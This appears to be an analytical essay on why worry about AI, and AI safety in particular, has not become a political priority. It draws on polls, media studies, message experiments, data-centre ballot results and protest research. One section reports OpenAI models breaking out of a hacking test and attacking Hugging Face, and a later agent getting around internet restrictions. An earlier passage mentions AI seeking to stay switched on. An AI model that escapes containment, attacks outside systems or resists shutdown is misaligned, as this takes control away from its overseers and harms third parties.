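Researchers in the same survey also rated how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%) and AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%). This order resembles the public's, since false or mistaken output was also the most common reason Americans gave Civiqs for thinking AI unsafe.

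Researchers were similarly lukewarm about alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want. Over half considered it at least very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

People who specialise in AI risk rank the dangers differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, along with competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The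 researchers' examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The specialists' figure is high compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The definitions differ, because the specialists could also count civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Even so, much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes the 272 as people who specialise in assessing AI risk, and people who consider a danger minor seldom specialise in it.

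The data therefore indicate that the public is much more negative about AI overall than experts are, but that experts think serious accidents and attacks are more likely than the public does. There is no good evidence that the two groups differ on the probability of extinction. Specialists in AI risk clearly give severe harm a higher priority than the public does. AI researchers in general may do so too, but nobody seems to have asked them an open question about the world's most important problems, so their priorities can't be compared directly with Gallup's figures.

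### What the public hears when experts disagree

Disagreement among experts gives the public a reason to ignore all of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. When a journalist quotes both, most readers will conclude that nobody knows how large the risk is.

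Field surveyed 111 AI professionals and found two broad camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

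The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations of the basic ideas might change minds. But people who find a subject unconvincing tend not to read about it, so scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity. The survey's response rate was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

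Discussion does not necessarily resolve experts' disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. On the institute's larger panel, differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

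Disagreement of this kind shouldn't reassure anyone. Someone who gave the two groups in the adversarial collaboration equal weight would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, which is enormous. But few people reason this way about news stories. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) found that telling Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change strengthened their belief that humans are causing it, which in turn slightly increased their worry and support for action. AI safety advocates have no comparable consensus to report.

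Most AI researchers want more safety research, but they are split on whether to slow AI down, as many advocates want. When Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In addition, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A reporter could therefore easily find a researcher to dismiss the latest warning.

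News reports also tend to drop the conditions attached to experts' estimates of AI risk. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two recent examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A reader who sees "50%", "70%" and "5%" in three headlines can't tell how much the experts disagree, because they were answering different questions.

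### How news coverage affects priorities

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and measured how much coverage each issue received in the news media those voters used. The amount of coverage an issue received matched its importance to voters almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

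The study could not show that coverage caused the priorities. Editors may have covered what their audiences already cared about, or both may have responded to the same events. Ten years later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested causation by showing New Haven residents altered television newscasts over a week. In the group that saw extra stories about weaknesses in national defence, defence rose from sixth to second among eight national problems. Repeated coverage can therefore raise an issue's priority, at least in the short run.

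For AI safety, then, the subject of stories about AI matters as well as their number.

### What stories about AI are about

For years, news coverage of AI was fairly optimistic and mostly about business and technology. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), a review and analysis of such coverage, cites a study of five major American newspapers that found these two subjects predominated from 2009 to 2018. It also cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* reporting that found a consistently optimistic tone overall, with growing concern in later years about loss of control, ethics and jobs.

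*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most useful recent figures. It covers 31,252 articles about AI that outlets in six countries published in English between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify the articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into seven categories. They checked samples of its work by hand and found it fairly accurate. About 40% of the articles described at least one harm, and many described several, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

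| Category of harm | Share of US articles describing a harm | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% | 21.4% (Israel) |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.9% (Australia) |

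The fourth category includes extinction and loss of control, but also far more ordinary failures. In these stories, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to write about AI wiping out humanity.

If about 40% of American articles about AI described a harm, as in the entire sample, and 20% of those described a failure or limitation of AI systems, then about 8% of all American articles about AI did so. The share that discussed extinction or loss of control must have been smaller, so 8% is a rough upper limit. This estimate leaves out severe harm from deliberate misuse, but Allaham and colleagues found, for example, very few articles in left-leaning outlets about AI helping terrorists with biological weapons.

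The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so these figures probably underrepresent newspapers that charge readers. The data also end before the data-centre disputes of 2026. The researchers grouped environmental damage with inequality and jobs, so there is no separate figure for data centres.

More studies of this kind would help. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only 3.2% analysed news media. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), the technology that worries safety advocates most.

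### The rise and fall of attention since 2023

Attention to an issue rarely stays high for long. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and experts or interest groups are already alarmed by it.
2. A dramatic event alerts the public, which becomes alarmed and also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
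3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about a threat, and as another issue reaches the second stage.
5. The issue enters a long period of less attention, with occasional revivals. The institutions that governments set up in the second stage often survive.

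Elite attention to AI safety has followed this pattern fairly closely. The dramatic event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the statement on extinction came six months later. President Biden issued an executive order on safe AI just before the British government hosted an international "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of local elected officials, each with about 500 respondents, one in spring 2022 and the other in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect until 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. News coverage is a plausible cause, but some officials had presumably tried ChatGPT themselves, which may also have changed their views.

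AI researchers' views barely changed over roughly the same period. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median estimates of extinction risk were the same in 2022 and 2023 on the two questions asked in both years. This is what one would expect if the news mainly alerted people who had not been following AI.

In 2024 and 2025 politicians began to focus more on the drawbacks of caution. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next month, France hosted an "AI Action Summit", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute survived, as Downs would have predicted, though the word "safety" had become less fashionable.

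It is less clear that news coverage of severe risk fell. Several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found sharp increases in coverage of AI as a whole, but those studies don't measure coverage of severe risk separately. Allaham and colleagues do, but they combine nearly three years of articles, so their percentages can't show whether coverage of severe risk peaked in 2023.

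The cycle fits the public less well. In April 2023, when warnings about AI were already prominent in the news, most Americans still worried little about it in their daily lives. If most people never reached the second stage, "alarmed discovery," there was little public alarm to fade. That stage seems to have happened mostly among politicians and journalists in 2023.

Events in 2026 made AI harder to ignore. Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models on 12 June, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In October, OpenAI announced a set of mathematical results, and *Le Monde* quoted a mathematician who felt that the company had annihilated their field. Data centres also became an election issue in many American towns.

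Such a rise in coverage can make AI more salient while reducing the share of stories about severe harm. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a month, and eight concern loss of control. A year later it runs 300 in a month, mostly because of data centres and layoffs, and 15 concern loss of control. The number of stories about loss of control has almost doubled, but their share has fallen from 8% to 5%, and an occasional reader is more likely than before to associate AI with electricity bills.

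Downs also described the problems likely to go through the cycle. Most people don't suffer from them directly, the arrangements that cause them benefit many people or a powerful few, and they are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI safety has the first two features, and it develops the third over time. Extinction is a dramatic subject, but a danger that hasn't happened gives journalists little to report after the initial warning. By contrast, a household is reminded of a higher electricity bill every month, so attention to the near-term harms of AI should last longer than attention to severe risk, unless new incidents keep severe risk in the news.

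Downs's theory is only a rough guide because he gave no timetable. Almost any rise and fall in attention can fit it, and a new rise can count as either a revival or a new cycle.

### Whether stories of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. If they were right, advocates of AI safety would be raising the salience of their issue at the expense of other issues.

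Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they randomly assigned about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. The participants then rated their concern about various risks.

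In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence that a person's worry about one kind of AI risk does not displace their worry about another.

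But distraction could also happen in newsrooms and legislatures, which the experiments did not examine. Newspapers have limited space, and legislatures can hold only so many hearings. An editor who commissions a feature on extinction may drop one on biased hiring software, even if every reader can worry about both. Studying this would require data on what editors and legislators do, which survey responses can't supply.

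The experiments also measured concern rather than salience, since participants had just read about AI and could rate every risk as very worrying.

An experiment that briefly shows people a headline can establish that it affects those who pay attention to it, and roughly how they respond. It can't show whether they would have noticed the headline among the day's other news, how long the effect lasts, or whether they would act on it. A small effect from one headline might grow if people saw similar headlines every week, or shrink as they got used to them.

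To measure salience, researchers would need to vary coverage over weeks and then ask people an open question that did not mention AI. The New Haven experiments came close to varying coverage in this way. King, Schneer and White (2017) went further by having 48 mostly small American news outlets publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks. Over the week, the stories increased national discussion of those subjects on Twitter by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume. That is a substantial effect for small outlets, but it lasted only days, and posting about an issue is much easier than voting on it.

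## Why concern about AI has not become a political priority

Researchers and campaigners have offered five main explanations for why so many people worry about AI but so few treat it as a political priority. Other problems may crowd it out. The harm may seem distant, and people may see nothing they can do about it. Parties may gain little by raising it. Lobbyists may settle policy before the public notices. Without a disaster, the danger may not yet be obvious. No study has tested these explanations against one another. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that people act on AI when a nearby harm makes them angry and they can influence a decision about it. Data centres meet these conditions much better than AI safety does.

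### Competition from other problems

In 2026 midterm polls, American voters ranked the economy, health care and the war in Iran far above AI. Someone who can't afford a prescription is unlikely to vote based on a candidate's views on AI.

Most people don't seem to think of AI until a pollster mentions it, and this is probably a bigger obstacle than competition from issues such as inflation. AI does somewhat better when people don't have to choose between issues, and about a third of adults counted it among those that mattered to their vote. But hardly anyone gives AI even as a second answer to Gallup's open question.

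If issues compete for public attention, AI should also become a higher priority when other problems ease. Nobody can check this yet, because prices have been a leading complaint in the United States for as long as ChatGPT has existed.

This explanation assumes that people think of AI and the economy as separate issues, but Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that they do. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. The researchers suggest that people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot may therefore tell a pollster that the problem is unemployment. High prices can also help to make AI a political issue, because they make people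 less willing to pay for a data centre through their electricity bills.

Competition from other issues explains fairly well why AI ranks below the cost of living, but it doesn't explain well why hardly anyone mentions loss of control even as a secondary concern.

### A distant harm with nothing to do about it

Loss of control and extinction may be the wrong kind of harm to hold people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological barriers:

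- People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling harder to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will improve itself faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

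All three rest on general findings in psychology. The researchers apply them to AI without testing whether they cause the public's indifference.

The explanation that people avoid thinking about death is the least convincing. Plenty of movements have grown out of fear of death, including the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. The researchers anticipate this objection and argue that nuclear war was not abstract when the television film *The Day After* dramatised it in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that fear of death did not stop people from acting once they could picture the danger.

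The tendency to underestimate exponential growth fits the evidence somewhat better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is consistent with that tendency. But people also underestimated how fast COVID-19 would spread, and it still became Americans' leading concern once it had closed schools and filled hospitals.

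A simpler explanation than bias is that people reasonably pay less attention to things they think are unlikely, and most people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, as the researchers point out. About 60% tell pollsters they are concerned about loss of control, but people can be concerned about something they think is improbable.

People also have few ways to act against the harm. A parent who worries about chatbots can take away a phone, and a resident who dislikes a building project can speak at a planning meeting. Someone who becomes convinced that advanced AI could kill everyone can write to a legislator or join a small campaign group, but may well doubt that either would make a difference. The same can be true of a more concrete harm. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was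 up to them to retrain.

### Two tests of which harms move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

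Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract's claim that it came last in every demographic group is too strong, since it ranked fifth of six in some groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

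This method ranks messages without showing that any of them works. One of the 18 would have come first even if none had any effect on people, and participants didn't have to sign or attend anything. When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can also change the theme's result. An unpopular line about a chatbot that acted as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The researchers favour campaigning on everyday harms, and someone who believed in warning about extinction might have written better messages about extinction.

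Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, even though an attack with an AI-designed weapon would be a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. This result doesn't fit a simple contrast between everyday harms and catastrophes. The researchers think that worries about global security raised the scores. It may also help that people can picture a weapon and the person who would use it.

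Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers had preregistered the trial, which means they committed to a plan before seeing the data. In an earlier funding proposal on Manifund, the organisation had planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

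| Harm | Score on the mobilisation index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers gave the most effective harm that score and placed the others relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on that risk. An index of this kind can make a small difference look large. To use invented figures, suppose 23% of people would email their MP without reading anything, 24% after reading about extinction, and 30% after reading about environmental harm. If the index counted 23% as zero and 30% as 100, extinction would score 14, although it was only six percentage points below environmental harm. The index is therefore better evidence of the order of the harms than of the distances between them.

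Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so at least some acted on their stated willingness. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when they thought the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others. However, the researchers randomised what people read, not how they felt. People who anger easily about AI may already have been more inclined to sign petitions, in which case making others angry would achieve less than the correlation implies.

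If anger does lead to action, conditions for action have improved. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Half said they were worried.

Both tests found that messages about extinction moved people least. Jobs came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British one, but these results may not conflict, because the American test did not include environmental harm. Neither study shows how people would respond if they heard about extinction repeatedly, or from someone they trusted. A message that persuades few people to act may still be worth sending if those few are unusually committed.

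### Whether parties gain by raising AI

Politicians could make AI an election issue, but until recently most of them hardly mentioned it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) sorted party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the main parties' election programmes by topic. They found that AI and automation barely featured in the United States, Germany or Italy. The study may slightly understate the attention AI received, because it assigned each post to one dominant topic and the Italian programmes date from the 2022 election, before the release of ChatGPT.

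The researchers suspected that raising the issue brought no political benefit. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people, split about equally among the three countries. The questions were about jobs and automation, so the survey is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

Respondents knew little about the technology. When the researchers offered three descriptions of how systems such as ChatGPT work, only 24% picked the right one, fewer than would be expected from guessing. Many still had firm expectations, and 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

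The researchers then randomly showed people one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two and described the future as uncertain. Afterwards, people said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

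| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, so the abstract's conclusion that politicising AI reduces political engagement is too broad. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement increased willingness by 6.7 points, though this may be chance, because the researchers examined many subgroups. On this measure, a politician would have put a few people off by praising AI or weighing its advantages and drawbacks, but would have lost nothing and gained little by attacking it.

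Nearly 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company made the researchers put the petition link at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could measure how the statements affected promises to sign but not actual signing.

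The effects did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. A sample of that size could have missed a small lasting effect, but probably not one as large as the original 6.7 points. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have overshadowed a single statement.

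Battiston and colleagues infer several reasons for parties to keep quiet about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters, but these statements mostly weakened the views people already held. Optimists became more concerned after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less concerned after reading the optimistic one. All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, so the pessimistic message had no particular advantage in winning support for these policies. Nobody knows yet who will lose most from AI, so it is hard for parties to decide whose votes to seek.

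This account of politicians' reasoning is plausible, but the researchers studied only voters. They also cite earlier work in which promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or jobs moving abroad. People may find it harder to get angry at a technology than at a group or company they can blame.

Other researchers think AI could divide voters quite easily. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. Many expected it to harm consumers and replace workers, and these beliefs already followed party lines. People who held them preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because voters can be divided on an issue and still move towards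 the middle when a politician makes a speech about it. But Borwein and colleagues' results give parties reason to expect that a sustained campaign could work where one short statement did not.

By 2026 some American politicians had evidently decided that AI could win them votes. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that data centres featured prominently in the platforms of Democratic candidates in Texas. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, had called for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centres, whose projected cost was approaching $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had urged her opponent to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Their campaigns show that parties' reluctance to talk about AI had limits, at least when the subject was unpopular data centres and a tax break for them.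 Their victories don't prove that the issue won them votes, since Democrats did well for other reasons too.

### Lobbyists and technical policy

Another explanation is that officials and companies settle AI policy among themselves. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies' expertise and access to officials usually get them their way on technical issues that voters ignore, but that they lose much of this advantage once voters pay attention. AI policy often involves issues of this kind, such as which models a developer must test before release, and few people would follow a debate about them.

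The public suspects that technology companies have too much influence. In a British survey reported by Global Government Forum, a news site about public administration, 84% of respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Just over half did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

Lobbying explains weak regulation better than it explains low salience. Lobbyists do well when voters aren't paying attention, but that doesn't mean they cause the inattention. They could help keep an issue quiet by stopping bills before they reach a public vote, but the industry's heavy political spending also creates news stories about AI. Investors and executives, including some connected with OpenAI, backed a political fund of about $125 million to influence American elections.

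Companies can lose policy fights over AI even when voters don't treat it as a priority. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Two months later, California required developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Low salience and technical policy may reinforce each other. People have little reason to follow an issue they never get to decide anything about, and when nobody follows it, legislators have little reason to fight over it in public. If so, a campaign could break the cycle by forcing a simple public decision, even on a fairly minor question.

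### When AI agents broke out of their tests

In July 2026, it became harder to call loss of control hypothetical, as people reasonably had for years. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the test infrastructure, broke out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. Observers called the incident a "warning shot" and the first real case of AI escaping control, though its immediate consequences were limited.

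The press covered the incident. Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), an explainer for general readers, describes the debate it stirred about guardrails and how far AI agents can act on their own. International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026) reports that in September, after disclosing that another agent had found a way around internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it checked new network controls.

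There is little sign that AI safety rose sharply among Americans' concerns after a real example appeared. In September, still only about 1% of Americans named any kind of technology as the country's chief problem. This suggests that the lack of a real example was not the only thing holding concern back.

One reason is that many people never heard about the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and August. Most participants had not heard of the attack before their session, although the August groups met three to four weeks after OpenAI revealed its part in it.

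In the July round, the firm tried to make catastrophic risk plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August round, the firm described the Hugging Face attack instead. Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed real to them.

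The focus groups were small and had no control group. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the story may not fully explain the reaction. Still, if people had avoided the subject mainly because they could not face thinking about death, a more believable threat should have made them more defensive. Instead they took it more seriously, which fits better with the idea that they had thought it unlikely.

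Even in July, the participants supported six measures, including a "kill switch" and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Advocates may therefore be able to win support for policies without convincing people of extinction risk, though support in a focus group does not mean that people would vote on the issue.

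The 2026 incidents are evidence against the claim that a warning shot would be enough to make AI safety a priority, but they are a weak test of whether a disaster would be enough. No ordinary household lost money or power because of the Hugging Face attack, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a dispute between two technology companies. An accident doesn't have to kill anyone to change public opinion. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no known deaths, but more than 100,000 people left their homes, and it became a lasting symbol of the dangers of nuclear power. An AI accident that closed hospitals for a day might have a similar effect.

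### What voters rejected when they rejected data centres

Data centres show that an issue connected with AI can become a political priority very quickly. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*), losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Gearino's *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (2026) describes Ohio as the centre of the movement.

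These contests had almost everything AI safety lacks. The harm was close and immediate, residents knew which company to blame, and they had a voting date and a good chance of winning. Developers had plenty of money, and residents of one New Mexico county received flyers promising investment and well-paid jobs. But developers rarely won when the public made the decision.

Data centres differ from AI safety in so many ways that comparing the two can't establish which difference matters most. The example of jobs suggests that a harm people can picture may still need someone to blame and a decision to oppose before it becomes political. Losing a job is as concrete as a higher electricity bill, and in surveys more people worry about jobs than about most other effects of AI. But people often see retraining as their own responsibility, and there is rarely a local vote on whether an employer may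 use AI.

The score of 40 out of 41 also overstates how strongly the country feels. Measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute and opponents are well organised. Towns with no proposed data centre, or whose residents welcomed one, had no reason to hold a vote.

These voters were probably not voting mainly about AI. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and connects them with a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Ruddock quotes an organiser in Texas who said that rural voters resented tax breaks for data centres when officials claimed to have no money for schools. People have made similar complaints about factories, warehouses and sports stadiums.

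Concern about AI probably contributed to the votes against data centers too. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs, land use and local control. Some people who distrust AI may have welcomed a chance to vote against something connected with it. A community that would accept noise and higher bills for a hospital may also refuse them for a technology it expects to destroy jobs.

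Researchers could separate these motives with a survey experiment. They would describe the same building, with the same demand for water and power, to three randomly chosen groups of residents, but call it an AI data centre in one group, a data centre for storing photographs in another and a factory in the third. If opposition were equally strong in all three groups, AI would have little to do with it. Researchers could also return to the 41 places in a year to see whether residents who had campaigned against data centres had started asking candidates about other AI policies.

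For now, the ballot results are strong evidence that land, water and power bills are salient where a company wants to build, and weaker evidence that AI is. They are hardly evidence about AI safety, because the measures restricted where companies may build, and a developer turned away by one town can still train the same model in another.

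## Whether dramatic protest gains or loses support

People who fear losing control of advanced AI can't put their case to a local vote, as opponents of data centres often could, and some have turned to dramatic advocacy to get public attention. This may do them more harm than good if people who notice a protest turn against its aims. Most research on this question concerns climate change, because climate activists have blocked roads and thrown soup at paintings often enough for researchers to measure the effects.

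A protest can put people off in three ways that are easy to confuse. A driver stuck behind a climate blockade may dislike the protesters. She may support their movement less, for example by cancelling a donation to a climate group. Or she may turn against the cause and oppose a climate policy she used to favour. Only the last counts as backfire, although a movement also has problems if nobody wants to join it.

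### The experiments behind the activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff coined the term "activist's dilemma" for the trade-off between attention and popular support. They ran six experiments, three of them preregistered, with about 3,400 participants in all. They compared reactions to moderate protest and "extreme" protest, which they define as actions people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

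This definition covers very different behaviour. In one scenario, which the psychologist Colin Davis (2022) describes in *‘Just Stop Oil’s’ Tomato Juice on van Gogh*, animal rights activists drugged a security guard to break into a laboratory and remove animals. In others, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, activists blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic or held up traffic heading to a Donald Trump rally. The Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto reports that the researchers also used scenarios about police violence and gun control.

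In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less if it used extreme tactics, largely regardless of what they already thought about the issue. Conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less when they blocked a clinic, and liberals supported anti-Trump protesters less when they blocked a road.

The Trump experiment also found a backfire effect. The Washington Examiner's *The Activist's Dilemma* quotes the result that support for Trump rose significantly among people who read about the blockade (F(1, 108) = 5.80, p = .018), but not among people in the moderate protest or control groups. By a standard conversion, the effect is modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in that comparison.

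In the last three experiments, the researchers tested an explanation with four steps:

1. People see the extreme action as immoral.
2. They feel less emotional connection to the movement.
3. They identify with it less, meaning that they are less likely to think of its members as people like themselves.
4. They support it less.

The data fit this sequence, but the researchers randomised only which protest people read about, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational. People who were already less sympathetic to the movement may have been quicker to condemn the protest.

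The evidence about support for the cause is weaker than the evidence about support for the movement. Feinberg and colleagues report that in five of the six experiments, negative reactions to the protest led people to support the cause less. This indirect effect can exist even when average support for the cause hardly falls, if something else about the protest increases support. Davis calls the effects on the cause "somewhat mixed" and thinks the negative ones may be specific to actions that involve a threat of violence.

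Activists seem to expect the opposite. In a pilot study, Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists, who thought extreme actions would increase popular support for their cause. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take part in extreme protest. Willer suggests that people heavily invested in a movement tend to overestimate how strongly everyone else feels about it.

Willer also accepts some exceptions. People may not judge protesters harshly for using force against a repressive dictatorship, and several revolutions won broad support. He adds that protesters who block a road could hold signs explaining why the matter is urgent, so that drivers have an explanation for the delay other than the protesters' selfishness.

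### Whether a larger audience makes up for lost goodwill

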